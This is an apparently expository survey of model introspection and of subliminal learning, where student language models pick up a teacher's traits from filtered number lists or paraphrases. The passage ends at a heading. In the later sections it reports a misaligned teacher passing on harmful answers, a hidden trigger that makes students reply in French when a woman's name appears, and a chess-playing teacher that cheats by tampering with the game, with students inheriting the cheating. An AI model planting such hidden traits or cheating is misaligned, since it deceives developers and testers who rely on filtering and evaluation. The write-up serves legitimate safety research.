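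Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their experiments. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The main reply is that the experiments tested whether people know the causes of their responses, not whether they know their current states. The shoppers were wrong about why they preferred a pair, but nothing suggests that they were wrong about which pair they preferred. In the original article, Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know their own sensations, evaluations and plans better than observers do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson went further in 2002 and conceded that people have privileged access to the causes of a response when those causes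 are conscious.

By the same reasoning, a model might be right that it prefers gambles and wrong about why. But a trait is a pattern across many occasions, and people often learn their own patterns by remembering what they have done. A model in a new conversation usually has no record of earlier ones. The reply to Nisbett and Wilson therefore gives more support to statements about favourites than to descriptions of one's own traits.

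### Could a rational speaker be blind to its own traits?

Sydney Shoemaker argued that some ignorance of oneself is impossible for a rational creature. He imagined a "self-blind" person, who reasons well, has ordinary beliefs and pains, and understands what beliefs and pains are, but cannot recognise her own. She might judge "It's snowing, but I don't believe that it is." She could not tell others what she believed, so she could not cooperate with them. She might see herself taking aspirin without grasping that she was in pain. A rational person would not be like this, so Shoemaker concluded that no rational person is self-blind. In his view, part of what it is for a rational creature to believe something is to believe that it believes it.

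If this argument applied to language models, a model with a preference would automatically know that it had one. But the argument applies only to a rational creature that has ordinary mental states and concepts of them. The condition about concepts is the easiest to grant, since models use words like "believe" and "prefer" competently when they write about people. Whether models have beliefs or pains is disputed. Critics such as Hilary Kornblith and Quassim Cassam doubt that even people are as rational as such arguments require. An assistant that ranks owls above all other animals and then says it has no favourite comes close to the absurd remark about snow. Never making such remarks would not show that a model knows its own mind, because it learned from human writing, where they are rare.

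Even if a model met all of Shoemaker's conditions, his argument would cover beliefs and pains but not habits. A perfectly rational person can fail to notice that she interrupts people. Habitually choosing the riskier bet is more like interrupting than like believing that it is snowing, so the argument does not rule out unreported traits. It also does not explain how a model would know its own beliefs and pains. Amy Kind points out that even if every rational creature knows its own mind, it might do so by inner sense.

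### Causes, outsiders and independent checks

Researchers have proposed standards for models' self-reports that don't require first deciding whether models have minds. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. In one of their examples, a Google Gemini model wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process in six steps, which included reading the poem aloud several times. This report doesn't meet the definition, because the model had no means of reading aloud and its description most likely imitates what human writers say about their work.

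Comșa and Shanahan also asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan count this as minimal introspection because the temperature influenced the sentence, which in turn influenced the answer. They offer the replies as illustrations and did not measure how often the model was right.

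In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that a state can cause an accurate report of itself without introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she correctly says she has a fever, her temperature has caused the report, but she learned of it the same way the experimenter did. They propose that a model introspects only if it can learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

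They then repeated the temperature test on four GPT and Gemini models, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. Whatever the real temperature, the models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one. Song and colleagues also had the models judge one another's sentences. A model's judgement of its own temperature was no more accurate than the other models' judgements of it, and neither was better than chance. With accuracy this low, the reports do not reliably meet the looser definition either.

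Temperature is unusually hard for a model to report, though, because the network never receives the setting, whereas an owl trait is in the weights that compute the answer. So a model could fail to detect its temperature and still describe its traits well.

A model can also predict its own replies better than an outsider can, even without observing its own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes self-simulation, in which the model internally computes the reply it would give and bases its answer on that reply. An outsider cannot recover the simulated reply from the prompt alone. Someone who wants to know whether the model would pick the owl picture can accept such a self-prediction if the simulated choice matches the real one.

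In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) address the harder question of whether AI systems have experiences or desires that matter morally. They regard current models' self-reports as unreliable. They suggest training models on questions about themselves that have checkable answers, hoping that accuracy will carry over to questions that can't be checked. They would then test whether the reports stay consistent across contexts and between similar models, how confident and resilient the reports are, and whether measurements of the model's internals support them. Comșa and Shanahan worry that such training could produce a "mysterious" ability whose causes nobody could trace.

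Consistency is a weak check on a model's reports about its traits, because a model trained to deny having favourites may do so in every context. Behaviour is a better check. Researchers have to rely on people's reports to learn which brain scans go with pain, so the scans are not a fully independent check on those reports. But they can test a model for a preference for owls by counting the owls in its stories, without asking it about its preferences.

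### Accuracy, self-specificity and causal dependence

These proposals lead to three tests. Accuracy tests whether a report matches separate measurements of the model's behaviour. Self-specificity tests whether the report fits that model better than it fits others. Causal dependence tests whether changing the trait changes the report when the question stays the same.

A model can describe itself accurately without access to its own traits. Suppose nine out of ten assistants tend to agree with their users, and all ten say that they do. Nine of the reports are accurate, but all ten could come from general knowledge about assistants. Similarly, Nisbett and Bellows's participants accurately explained their ratings of intelligence, but their explanations could have come from general knowledge about how people judge intelligence.

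To test for self-specificity, an experimenter can compare each model's self-report with its own behavior, then swap the reports and compare each with the other model's behavior. Suppose model A puts owls in 40% of its bedtime stories and model B in 5%, and each predicts 10% for itself. A's prediction is off by 30 percentage points and B's by 5. After the swap, A's is off by 5 and B's by 30. The errors total 35 points either way, so the predictions are not self-specific. If A instead predicts 20%, the errors total 25 points before the swap and 45 after it. The predictions are now self-specific, although A's is only half its true rate.

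The test is fair only if both models have the same evidence. If A has just written ten stories in the conversation, it could predict its rate by counting the owls in them. To meet Song and colleagues' standard, the experimenter should also show B the stories, ask it to predict A's rate, and see whether A still predicts it more accurately.

The woman with the thermometer passes the tests for accuracy and causal dependence, since she would have said something different if the temperature had been different. But she has no advantage over anyone else who can read the thermometer. A report can also depend on a state without being an accurate guide to it. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate states such as happiness and interest from 0 to 9. Shifting a model's activations in the direction associated with a state moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32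 combinations of model and state. But the ratings were only weakly related to the state measured just before the question. Even where the relationship was significant and positive, the measured state explained on average only 2% of the variation in the ratings.

A self-report can also be accurate and specific to the speaker without causally depending on the trait it describes. A developer might fine-tune a model on stories about owls and also on the sentence "I tend to write about owls". The sentence would be true of this model and false of most others. But if later training stopped the model from writing about owls, it might still say that it does.

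The same thing could happen even if no one trained the model to say the sentence. Fine-tuning on owl stories might make "owl" more probable in stories and, separately, in answers to questions about the model. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning cannot rule this out, because the training would have changed both the stories and the answers. The experimenter has to change the trait another way, such as by altering the activations that make owls appear in the stories, and then ask the model about itself again. The alteration must not work by suppressing the word "owl" everywhere, because that would change the self-description whether or not the trait had caused it.

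## Experiments that pass a trait through unrelated data

A model fine-tuned on owl stories has read the word "owl" thousands of times, so the word may well turn up later when the model describes itself. Subliminal learning removes this exposure, because the student model trains on text that never mentions an animal and still starts naming owls.

### From an owl-loving teacher to a student trained on numbers

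Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in a 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in April 2026. In their main experiment, the researchers use a system prompt to make a teacher model love owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, give a typical exchange. The teacher is given five three-digit numbers and asked for up to ten more, and it replies "654, 823, 571, 298, 436" and so on. A program then discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining requests and replies, without the owl prompt.

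The experiment also needs a second student, trained in the same way on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal. Fine-tuning on numbers can itself change a model's answers about animals, but it would do this to both students. The gap that Nature Asia reports, over 60% against 12%, must therefore come from the teacher's preference.

Cloud and colleagues got the effect with computer code and written-out reasoning about maths problems as well as with numbers. They also used a misaligned teacher, meaning one that gives harmful answers. Its student gave harmful answers too, although the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the data.

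The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. A preference for owls passed from one copy of GPT-4.1 to another, but not to a Qwen model, which has different weights. If the numbers contained a code that any model could learn, the Qwen student should have learned it too.

### Why shared weights matter

A short derivation shows why a common starting point could matter. Suppose the teacher and student begin with identical weights, and that training changes the teacher's weights by a small vector *D*. For a given input, let *J* be the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by *JD*.

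The student trains to match the teacher's outputs on that input. If the student's weights have changed by *d*, half the squared error is

$$L(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert Jd - JD \rVert^2$$

At the start *d* is zero and the gradient is −*J*ᵀ*JD*. One step of gradient descent with learning rate *η* therefore changes the student's weights by

$$d = \eta\, J^{\top} J D$$

The inner product of this step with the teacher's own change is

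$$D^{\top} d = \eta\, D^{\top} J^{\top} J D = \eta\, \lVert JD \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change. This holds for any input, even if the teacher changed by learning about owls and the student is matching it on lists of numbers.

In a model with two weights and one output, where *J* = (1, 2) and *D* = (0.3, −0.1), the teacher's output changes by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's step is 0.1 × 0.1 × (1, 2) = (0.01, 0.02). The inner product of this step with *D* is positive (0.003 − 0.002 = 0.001), and the distance between the two sets of weights falls from 0.316 to 0.314. The student has moved towards the teacher overall, even though its second weight went up while the teacher's went down.

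The result therefore doesn't guarantee that any given trait appears. Suppose the tendency to name owls rises as the second weight falls. Then the teacher becomes more likely to name owls and the student less likely, even though the student is closer to the teacher in both its weights and its output on the training input. If owl-naming depended on the first weight instead, the student would acquire the trait, but at a thirtieth of the teacher's strength.

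This guarantee does not hold for a student that starts from different weights, because its Jacobian is different. If its Jacobian is *J*′ = (1, 4) and it is trained to make the same change of 0.1 in its output, its step is proportional to (0.1, 0.4). The inner product of that vector with *D* is 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01, which is negative. The student may still happen to move the right way on another input, but the algebra does not ensure it.

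Cloud and colleagues saw a similar effect in small networks that classify handwritten digits. As Blank and colleagues describe the experiment, the teacher had one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs. A student trained only to match the three extra outputs classified over 50% of test digits correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

The derivation covers only teachers whose weights have changed. If a system prompt makes the teacher love owls, the teacher has the same weights as the student, so *D* is zero and the formula predicts nothing. The derivation also assumes that the student takes one small step and is trained on the teacher's exact outputs, but in the number experiments it takes thousands of steps and is trained only on numbers sampled from the teacher.

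The derivation also doesn't rule out transfer between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested for it in small Pythia models, most with 160 million parameters. They counted how often a student's probability of naming the teacher's animal was higher than that of every comparison student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students met this criterion, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those that did. When the two differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, 19% met it, with a median gain of 0.8 points. That is far more often than expected by chance, so shared weights aren't strictly necessary, but they make the effect much larger. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that had damaged the student's general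 ability to predict text.

Tests on larger models have mostly found no transfer of the trait. Blank and colleagues trained student models of five sizes on numbers generated by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that favored cats. The 7-billion-parameter student named cats 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0% before training. For the other four sizes, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

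Tang and colleagues got more even transfer between models with a different method, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. They screened the text for references to the animal, but the student could still learn from the probability the teacher gave the word "bear" at each point. In a variant that used only the teacher's most probable words, excluding animal names from the comparison removed nearly all the transfer from the 160-million-parameter model to one with 410 million parameters. Training on probabilities can therefore pass on a trait in a way that no one could detect by reading the training text.

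### What the numbers carry

With a prompted teacher, something in the numbers must shift the student's weights towards a preference for owls. Researchers have proposed three explanations, which differ in how much of the process they cover.

Amir Zur and colleagues proposed token entanglement as an explanation for how the trait is passed on. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a stored vector for that token. There are far more tokens than dimensions in the internal state, so the vectors cannot all be independent. Raising the score of "owl" therefore also raises the scores of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". A teacher model that favors owls would write "087" slightly too often, and a student model that learned to write "087" more often would become more likely to say "owl".

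Simon Schrodi and colleagues tested this by training students only on tokens that are not entangled with the animal, and the students still acquired the preference. Entanglement may contribute to the effect but isn't necessary for it. Blank and colleagues add that a simple link between two tokens should make a student answer "cat" to any question about animals, but their students never named the cat as their least favourite animal.

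Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to what they call divergence tokens. At most positions in a list, a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would write the same next number. Divergence tokens occur at the few positions where the teachers' most probable numbers differ, and the data depend on which animal the teacher loves only at those positions. When the researchers left these positions out of the training loss, the effect disappeared.

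*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) supports this with a method that estimates how much each training token influenced the finished student. For most animals, the influential tokens were largely divergence tokens, and training on the most influential of the other tokens did not reproduce the effect. Divergence tokens explained the effect less well in OLMo, another family of open models.

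Models seem to differ in whether transfer depends on the order of the numbers or only on how often each one appears. Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its replies, which kept every number but destroyed the sequences, and transfer fell sharply. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then filled new lists with random draws at those frequencies. The random lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo.

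Divergence tokens locate the signal in the data but don't explain why learning them should make a model favour cats in conversation. Blank and colleagues try to explain this with steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed vector that someone adds to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour in one direction. They computed one for each teacher by averaging, over many number prompts *x*, the change that the system prompt makes to the activations *h*:

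$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\,\big]$$

They computed a second vector, *v*_student, from how fine-tuning changes the student's activations on the same prompts. On their account, adding the teacher's vector to a model makes it talk about cats and also changes which numbers it picks, in ways that depend on that model's particular weights. The filter removes the talk of cats but leaves the number choices. The student can predict those choices better by shifting its own activations in the same direction, and that shift also makes it talk about cats. In another model, the vector for cats would affect numbers differently, so the data would not push that model towards cats.

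Blank and colleagues intervened on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the teacher's vector from its activations while it generated numbers, but kept the cat prompt, students acquired almost none of the preference. When they removed the prompt and added the vector instead, students did acquire it. In the fine-tuned student, resetting the activations along *v*_student to their original values removed over half of the preference. Adding *v*_student to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced the preference. These results are good evidence that the vector helps cause the preference, but they leave part of the effect unexplained in Qwen, where adding *v*_student produced less cat-naming than fine-tuning did.

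The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, students tended to acquire preferences for those whose vectors strongly shifted Qwen's stated favourites. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vectors had no effect on the stated favourites and students did not acquire the preference. This correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions. Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation among fine-tuned Pythia teachers, but could no longer detect it after adjusting for how strongly each teacher preferred its animal.

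The steering account is compatible with divergence tokens, because a small shift in the teacher's activations would change its most probable number only where two candidates were nearly tied.

### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

Todd Nief and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the transfer depends on how the student is fine-tuned. They trained students at many LoRA ranks, where a higher rank lets training change the weights more freely. Transfer was weak at low ranks, rose to a peak, then fell at higher ranks. The peak was at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. Transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models.

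Feng and colleagues attribute the rise and fall in transfer to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, the rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the fully fine-tuned student.

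When Feng and colleagues increased the data to 500,000 different sequences, every student acquired the preference strongly, including the fully fine-tuned one, even though the earlier results suggested that full fine-tuning was safe. Repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect. After 40 passes over 10,000 sequences, the higher-rank students still named cats less often than they did after two passes over 25,800.

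Feng and colleagues explain both findings by regularisation, meaning anything that discourages complicated solutions. A student with many adjustable weights and few examples can memorise the lists one by one. A low-rank student has less room to do this, and half a million lists are harder to memorise. The simpler way to fit the data is then to shift towards the teacher's general tendency, including its preference for cats. To test this, they trained rank-256 students on 10,000 sequences with a penalty on large changes to the weights. Such students had barely acquired the preference without the penalty, but with it they acquired it at least as strongly as an ordinary rank-8 student.

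Other evidence against the LoRA claim comes from different models and measures. Amjith and colleagues found that the log-probability of naming the teacher's favourite rose by 3.87 nats at rank 8 and still rose by 3.42 nats at rank 256, and that it rose in all 12 students at each rank. Their fully fine-tuned students of the cat-favouring teacher also named cats more often than the original model did. Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia by adjusting all the weights with plain gradient descent, an optimiser that Blank and colleagues had found too crude to produce the effect.

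The effect also appears without LoRA, so "artifact" is the wrong word for it. Nief and colleagues were right about the narrower claim that full fine-tuning transfers little or nothing at the usual scale of 10,000 examples. Feng and colleagues report each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures are closer to what is possible than to what a developer should expect. It is still unclear how the original GPT-4.1 results came about, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the method its fine-tuning service uses.

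Nief and colleagues also found that whether a student expresses a learned preference can depend on the system prompt. They trained students on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". When asked for a favourite under the same prompt, a rank-32 student named wolves 50.4% of the time, compared with 19.9% under a prompt that called the model ChatGPT and 12.9% with no system prompt. Switching the LoRA correction on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. A tester who changes the system prompt can therefore miss a strong preference. Feng and colleagues used the default prompt in both training and testing, so they did not test whether the preference depended on it.

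### Dolphins in hostile sentences

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) used ordinary prose instead of numbers as training data, while trying to keep its meaning fixed. The researchers wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that loved a particular animal paraphrased them. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

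Students trained on the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and too small to distinguish from chance for owls.

Gisler and colleagues then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insult dolphins, including one that calls them "vicious bullies". Students trained on these paraphrases still named dolphins 18.1 points more often than the comparison students. The comparison students were trained on equally hostile sentences about dolphins and showed no significant change from the untrained model, so exposure to text about dolphins doesn't by itself explain the difference.

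The filter is the weak point, because a teacher that loves dolphins might soften an insult too slightly for it to catch, and a student could learn from that. A second model rechecked the paraphrases, and the researchers read the ones it flagged. They found softened or reversed sentiment in 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases, but they did not have people judge how faithful the paraphrases were overall. A related experiment called phantom transfer, in which a teacher answers ordinary instructions, gives some reason for suspicion. Later investigators found traces of the teacher's preference in that data, which people and models could often spot. Subtle wording of that kind would be easier to understand as a channel than number choices, though it could hardly explain the results with numbers.

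### Skills, triggers and cheating at chess

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) asked whether student models could also pick up traits that are hard to produce with any prompt.

One of their teachers had learned to count letters in lists of unusual words with 97.6% accuracy. It then answered 11,000 general instructions, from which the researchers removed anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on these answers counted correctly 44.1% of the time, up from 27.3%. A comparison student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. When the researchers let training adjust only the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different positions in the text, the teacher's student reached 59.8%. The best written instructions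 they tried raised the original model's score to only 29.8%.

A harder task was to imitate a small neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others. No model could have seen this network in its earlier training. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn the task, and its answers accounted for 92% of the variation in the correct outputs. The answers of a student trained on the teacher's unrelated word lists and general answers accounted for 38%, compared with 27% for the best linear formula.

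That result depended on the student learning from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. A student that saw only the words the teacher wrote learned to reply with four numbers, but the numbers were no better than always giving the average. Dubiński and colleagues tried three random networks and put this result, the best of the three, in the main text. For the other two, the students accounted for 21% and 25% of the variation and did slightly worse than the straight-line formula.

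These skills also test the steering-vector account. Dubiński and colleagues used the correct answers to find the steering vector that most improved an untrained model. On the random network, the vector and the student each accounted for 39% of the variation. But when they moved every input to a point halfway between whole numbers, the vector fell to 11% and the student only to 29%, so the student had learned something broader than this vector supplied. This does not fully refute the account, because they added the vector at one layer and one position, whereas Blank and colleagues sometimes added theirs at every layer and throughout the prompt.

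In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Researchers call such a hidden rule a backdoor. The students were trained only on the teacher's number sequences and its probabilities for each number. Three students then answered in French on 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% of prompts with female names, and never on prompts with male names or no name. Most of the effect carried over to names that the teacher had not been trained on. A tester who asked these students a thousand questions without a woman's name would see no sign of the trait.

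The backdoor was sensitive to the training method. When both teacher and student could adjust all layers at the same rank, French replies never exceeded 1%. With sampled numbers instead of probabilities, French replies peaked at 17%, and that took 4.5 million sequences.

In the last experiment, the teacher played chess against a strong program that it could beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. A steering vector made it try this in nearly every game. Students trained on its numbers, again with probabilities, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. To test whether disturbed numbers were enough to make a model misbehave, Dubiński and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers steered with random vectors of the same strength. None of these students tried to cheat in more than 7.3% of games.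 With 64 games per student, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

### A known cause in an unusual setting

These experiments can establish causes because the researchers choose the teacher's trait and can train a second student on data from an otherwise identical teacher without it. If the first student cheats at chess and the second doesn't, the teacher's trait caused the difference.

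Experimenters know less about what the student has acquired than about the teacher's trait, which they chose. Even the teacher's behaviour does not fully predict what the student will learn. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned some teachers to favour bears, using documents about people who love bears. The teachers were about equally biased whether the statements of love came at the start or the end of each document, but their students acquired much less of the preference when the statements came at the start.

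The experiments also can't show how often this happens in ordinary training. In most of them, a single teacher with one strong trait writes all the data, and the researchers often adjust the training until the effect is visible. A developer's data usually come from many sources, which might dilute any one model's influence. The data may also mention the trait openly, which could strengthen the effect, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest that a large dataset offers no protection in itself. To find out whether a commercial model acquired a preference this way, a developer would need a second copy trained on the same material from a source without the preference, and developers rarely have a reason to pay for one.

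## What these students say when asked for a favourite

If a student of an owl-loving teacher answers "owl", it may have acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept. To tell which, Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers that hate the animal or colour in question and teachers that only think about it.

### Students of a cat-hating teacher

The hate prompt is the love prompt with the sentiment reversed, so it still tells the teacher to think about the animal all the time. The "think about" prompt says only that the animal is always on the teacher's mind, with no attitude toward it. Each student trains on 100,000 lists of two-digit numbers written by its teacher.

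If students acquire only the concept, a teacher that loves cats and one that hates them should have much the same effect on their answers to any question about animals. If they acquire the preference, students of a cat-hating teacher should name cats less often than the original model when asked which animal they love, and more often when asked which animal they hate. Amjith and colleagues sampled 250 answers from each cat student and counted how many named cats.

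| Model | "What animal do you love?" | "What animal do you hate?" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8% | 0% |
| Students of the cat-loving teacher | 42% | 0% |
| Students of the cat-hating teacher | 39% | 20% |

The answers about loved animals fit the concept explanation. A tester who knew nothing about the teachers would conclude that both groups of students love cats. The 20% is an average over three students, one of which named a cat in 60% of its answers while the other two almost never named one. The first student may therefore have acquired the teacher's hatred.

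Students of the cat-loving teacher never named a cat as an animal they hate. This does not establish a real preference, because "cat" could have become more likely in all their answers and still be too rare in these ones to appear. The rise from 8% to 42% on the love question multiplies the odds of "cat" by only about eight. If the original model would name a cat as a hated animal once in 10,000 answers, the same change would raise this to about once in 1,200, and most samples of 250 answers would contain no cat.

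Amjith and colleagues also measured log-probabilities for owls and crimson on questions about hated things. Every student was more likely than the original model to name its trait as something it hates, even when its teacher loved that thing. This would happen if the concept had become more available to the student, but not if the student had simply come to prefer it.

The teacher's attitude made a large difference for crimson. Students of the crimson-loving teacher named it as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, against 3% for students of the crimson-hating teacher. The gap is about 4.1 nats in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). For the two groups of cat students on the love question, it was 0.1 nats. Crimson students therefore acquired some of the teacher's attitude along with the concept. The teacher's hatred weakened the concept's effect but did not cancel it, since even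 students of the crimson-hating teacher gave "crimson" a higher log-probability as a favourite than the original model did.

It is unclear why cats and crimson differ. The researchers asked the cat students about loved animals and the others about favourites, but cats and owls still differed when the questions were swapped. The comparison also involves one model and only three students per hating teacher. The students' answers may understate what they learned, since measurements suggest that the teacher's hatred affected their weights, even for cats.

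### What a more available concept does

The model in these experiments, Qwen3-VL, reads images as well as text, so Amjith and colleagues could look for the concept without asking about favourites at all. They averaged each student's internal activations over 160 images unrelated to its trait, such as landscapes and clouds, and measured how far fine-tuning had moved this average towards images of the trait:

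$$\Delta_t = \frac{\langle \bar h_{\text{student}} - \bar h_{\text{original}},\ d_t \rangle}{\lVert d_t \rVert^2}$$

Here *d*ₜ is the difference between the original model's average activations for images of the trait and for images of comparable things, such as other animals. A shift of 100% would mean that the activations for a picture of clouds had moved that whole distance. For students of teachers that loved one of three animals or three colours, the average shift was 5.4%. For owls and crimson, the shift was about the same whether the teacher loved, hated or only thought about the trait.

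The students also named their own animal or colour sooner in unclear pictures. In one test, a photo of one animal gradually became a photo of another over nine steps, and the student had to say which animal it showed. Across several tests of this kind, 26 of 30 students switched to their own animal or colour earlier than students with other traits did. All of these students had teachers that loved the animal or colour in question, but a model can be quick to recognise something without liking it.

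A concept can become more available without its word becoming more likely everywhere. Tang and colleagues found that the animal's probability rose much more on questions about preferences than on arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where an animal would be a very odd continuation. Training on text about an animal also does not seem to be enough to make a student name it more often, since the comparison students that Gisler and colleagues trained on insults to dolphins named dolphins about as often as the untrained model did.

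### Owls in the pictures but no crimson

Amjith and colleagues' test with an image generator also included animals other than owls. The cat, leopard, lion and tiger students produced their own animal 4 to 9 percentage points more often than the original model did on prompts such as "A spotted animal." The effect was specific to each student's animal. Given "My favorite animal." and the same random starting noise, cat students produced more cats but no more lions, and lion students produced more lions and hardly any more cats.

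Across nine prompts such as "A rose.", colour students produced their colour only 0.6 points more often than the original model, and their pictures were nearly identical to the original model's. Where the original model already used the colour, the students increased its share of the picture from 43.8% to 47.6% of the pixels. But students with a different colour as their trait increased it just as much, to 47.8%, so the increase did not depend on which colour a student had as its trait.

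Stated favourites would poorly predict what these students put in their pictures. Students of the crimson-loving teacher named crimson in 65% of their answers, yet colour students as a group put almost none of their colour into pictures. Students of the owl-loving teacher did put owls in their pictures, though they named owls in only 9% of their answers.

Amjith and colleagues attribute the contrast to where in a prompt the student's change acts. Fine-tuning on numbers adds roughly the same vector to the activations at every token. They tested what such an even change can do by measuring how the original model's activations differ between prompts such as "A dress." and "A crimson dress.", then adding this difference, at up to twice its size, to the shorter prompt's activations. Adding it at the noun alone turned the dress crimson, but spreading the same total change over every token produced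 little crimson. Art styles also depended mainly on one word, "picture" in prompts like "A picture of an umbrella." An animal depends on the whole prompt, and spreading the change evenly was enough to produce a cat or an owl.

An alternative explanation is that the generator already produces cats more often than crimson objects, so a smaller change is enough to produce more of them. But when the researchers compared prompts where animals and colours started out about equally common, the evenly spread change still raised animals more than twice as much as colours. The original explanation is still incomplete, because a colour student's own vector produced no extra colour even when the researchers concentrated it on the noun at eight times its normal size. The vector moves a prompt only about 3% of the way towards naming the trait, so it may also be too weak or point in slightly the wrong direction.

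The pictures offer another test of sentiment. Amjith and colleagues gave the cat students four prompts about a loved animal, such as "An animal I love.", and four about a hated one. Students of the cat-loving teacher raised the share of cat pictures by 16.5 points on the love prompts and 25.2 on the hate prompts. Students of the cat-hating teacher raised it less on both, by 7.8 and 15.1 points. If the pictures expressed a love of cats, the cats should have appeared mostly on the love prompts, but both groups showed larger increases on the hate prompts.

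### A favourite close to the teacher's

Most experiments check only whether the student names the teacher's own favourite. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured what happens to the alternatives. For each teacher trait *z* and each possible answer *z*′, they calculated how much the answer's log-probability had changed, averaged over ten questions *q* about favourites:

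$$SL(z, z') = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{student of } z}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{original}}(z' \mid q)}\right]$$

With 30 colours, this gives a 30-by-30 table, which they call the trait-transfer matrix. They made such tables for colours, animals and cities, using five open models and several kinds of training data, with 900 students in total. In 678 cases (75.3%), some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait did. For example, a teacher whose favourite was emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". In 508 of the 678 cases, at least one of the answers that gained more came from the same group as the teacher's trait, such as the same family of hues or the same region of the world.

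The teacher's own trait gained the most in about 25% of cases, compared with about 3% expected if the gains had nothing to do with the teacher. The student learns something about the teacher's trait, but often only its general area.

The student of a teacher that prefers vermilion is an extreme case. Early in training, four red hues gained about equally. By the end, "red" had gained 10.89 nats, "scarlet" 6.21 and "vermilion" only 0.16. Among the 30 colours, this student gave scarlet 82.9% of the probability, red 17.0% and vermilion 0.0014%. The answer that gains most is not always the most likely, because a large gain can start from a tiny probability. These shares count only exact lowercase words, so the student may name each colour more or less often in free conversation. Still, a tester who asked it for a favourite colour would probably never get the answer "vermilion".

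When Zhao and Zhong gave a teacher two favourite colours, the student sometimes acquired only one. They compared each student with one whose teacher loved "two colors" without naming them. The student was more likely than the comparison student to name one colour and less likely to name the other in 22% of colour pairs that changed the teacher's activations in similar directions, and in 58% of pairs that changed them in opposing directions.

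All of these teachers favoured their traits, so the matrix can't separate concepts from preferences. It does show that a student's favourite can differ from the teacher's even when the data have changed the student a great deal.

### Choosing a panda and explaining the choice

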